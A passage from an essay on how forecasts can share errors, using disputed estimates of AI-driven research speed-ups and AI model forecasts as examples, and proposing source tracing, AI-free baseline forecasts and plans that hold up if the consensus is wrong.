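Tadepalli gives several reasons to doubt them. One is that Anthropic may have greatly expanded the computing power it uses for experiments. According to one model of AI research, doubling that computing power relative to its usual trend would by itself raise the pace of progress to 1.24 times normal. That would account for about 31% of the acceleration (measured in logarithms) on METR's main estimate of a doubled pace, and about 64% on the lower estimate of 1.4 times. The share of the acceleration that AI caused therefore depends heavily on which estimate is right.

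Tadepalli also doubts the polls, in which the reported speed-up reached 12 times in October. Even a speed-up of 7 times would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI surveyed its own researchers, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the latest AI. Tadepalli translates this into a speed-up of about 1.3 times. The survey is useful because it comes from another company, but OpenAI asked people to compare the latest AI with an earlier model, GPT-5.2, rather than with no AI, so 1.3 understates the total effect.

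The disagreement about superintelligence depends even more on theory. Lifland and colleagues assume that getting from automated AI research to AI that surpasses experts in nearly everything is just one more stage of research. Tadepalli points out that many sceptics expect a bottleneck at this step, such as a lack of data from other fields, and that METR's report contains no evidence on whether there is one. People who share Lifland and colleagues' assumption will draw the same conclusion from the report however carefully they read it.

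Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's findings imply that AI has sped up progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. To move from 4% to even odds, a forecaster needs evidence that is 24 times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it isn't. Evidence that is 10 times as likely would raise the chance to only 29%. Filtering the group's model to match METR's estimate treats the estimate as correct without weighing it against the earlier forecast.

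However, the 4% came from a model that Lifland and colleagues now think was wrong, and forecasters had recently underestimated AI in other ways, so a sensible starting figure was probably higher. METR also saw much more of Anthropic's evidence than other outsiders did.

The short forecasts could therefore share an error in the opposite direction from the earlier ones, though nothing yet shows that they do. They rely on the same source and the same theory, and some of the forecasters may be correcting for earlier forecasts that were too slow. Pollsters may have overcorrected in a similar way in 2026 after years of underestimating Republicans. Evidence from another AI company would help settle the question more than further forecasts from people who have read the METR report.

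### Tracing sources and counting evidence

The easiest precaution is to record where each forecast came from. In a summary, analysts could write "three models agree, all citing one news report" instead of "three models agree". If the Iraq estimate had listed the number of reports from each source, its readers would have seen that almost 100 came from one person and one each from three others.

When AI forecasters search the web, an organisation can save the pages each model used and check whether they share an original source. Pages at different web addresses may still share one, because many sites republish the same story. The organisation can then run the models again without the most important document. If the estimated risk rises from 10% to 30%, the forecast depends on that document, and checking it is a better use of time than consulting another model.

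People can do something similar by comparing their forecasts before and after a report. In August, the member of the AI Futures Project with the shortest timelines put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%. In November, all the authors expected it in 2027. Most of that change probably came from METR, although there was other news in those months.

Records also help when a source turns out to be unreliable. The claim from the Iraqi National Congress source came back into use because the report remained available after the fabrication notice. An organisation that lists the forecasts that depend on each source can correct them all at once.

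Shared sources explain only part of the overlap between AI forecasts, because models can also share errors from their training. To detect those errors, it is more useful to check whether the models were calibrated on past questions where they agreed than to check their sources.

### Keeping some forecasts free of AI

Some people should forecast before they consult a model or see its answer. Their forecasts preserve separate evidence and provide a baseline for measuring how much everyone else has moved towards the models. Spiro could use forecasts from before ChatGPT as a baseline, but an organisation has to create its own for new questions. Choosing these people at random for each question would avoid comparing AI enthusiasts with sceptics.

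Suppose a group of models typically misses by 1 point and the average of the unaided people typically misses by 1.5. If the two errors are unrelated, the best weighted average gives the people 31% of the weight and typically misses by 0.83. Now suppose the people look at the models' answers first and become no more accurate. If the correlation between the two errors reaches 0.67, the best weight on the people is zero.

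Human forecasts need not carry as much weight as the models' forecasts, and even one that carries no weight can be a useful warning. If people who know the subject estimate a risk at 40% and every model estimates it at 5%, someone should find out what those people know before the organisation acts.

### Planning for the consensus to be wrong

Tracing sources can reduce a shared error but can't guarantee that none remains, so a plan should also work reasonably well if the consensus is wrong. Mowshowitz applies this to AI, criticizing both plans that need more time than a fast scenario allows and plans that assume the crucial events will happen in 2027 and have no fallback if they don't.

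How much effort to spend on the overlap depends on the price of the precaution. Suppose a planner thinks an event has a 50% chance if the short forecasts are right and almost none if they are wrong. A precaution that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 50 is worth buying if the planner gives the short forecasts more than about a 4% chance of being right. If the precaution costs 20, that chance must be above about 80%. The planner can therefore often buy the cheaper precaution without settling whether the forecasters made a common mistake, but the decision about the more expensive one depends on the answer.

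In elections, past results were a better guide to the size of shared errors than to their direction. The same may be true of AI forecasts. If so, it makes more sense to test a plan against errors in both directions than to shift the forecast by the amount of the last error.

### When a correlated forecast is still the best one

One objection is that decision makers need a good forecast, not a diverse one. Suppose three models each typically miss by 1 point and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. Their average typically misses by 0.97 points, so the second and third models add almost nothing. But if the alternative is ten people who each typically miss by 4 points with independent errors, the people's average typically misses by 1.26 points, so the models are the better choice.

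In the venture tournament, a company that relied on the 346 managers instead of the best model because there were more of them would have made much worse choices.

The objection is right for a single decision. Overlap is a reason to be less confident in a group of models than in the same number of independent ones, but rarely a reason to replace them with something less accurate. In the supplier example, a company that counts the three models as one source still uses their 10% forecast and sensibly buys the standby.

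The argument for using the most accurate forecast is weaker when many organisations use the same model and others depend on all of them. Suppose 100 hospitals each have to decide whether to stockpile a drug. If each makes its own forecast and is right 90% of the time, independently of the rest, about ten will run short, and the chance that more than 20 will is less than one in 1,000. If they all follow a shared model that is right 95% of the time, an average of only five will run short, but there is a one in 20 chance that all 100 will. Each hospital does better with the model, but a health ministry that can help 20 hospitals and not 100 might reasonably prefer the less accurate separate forecasts.
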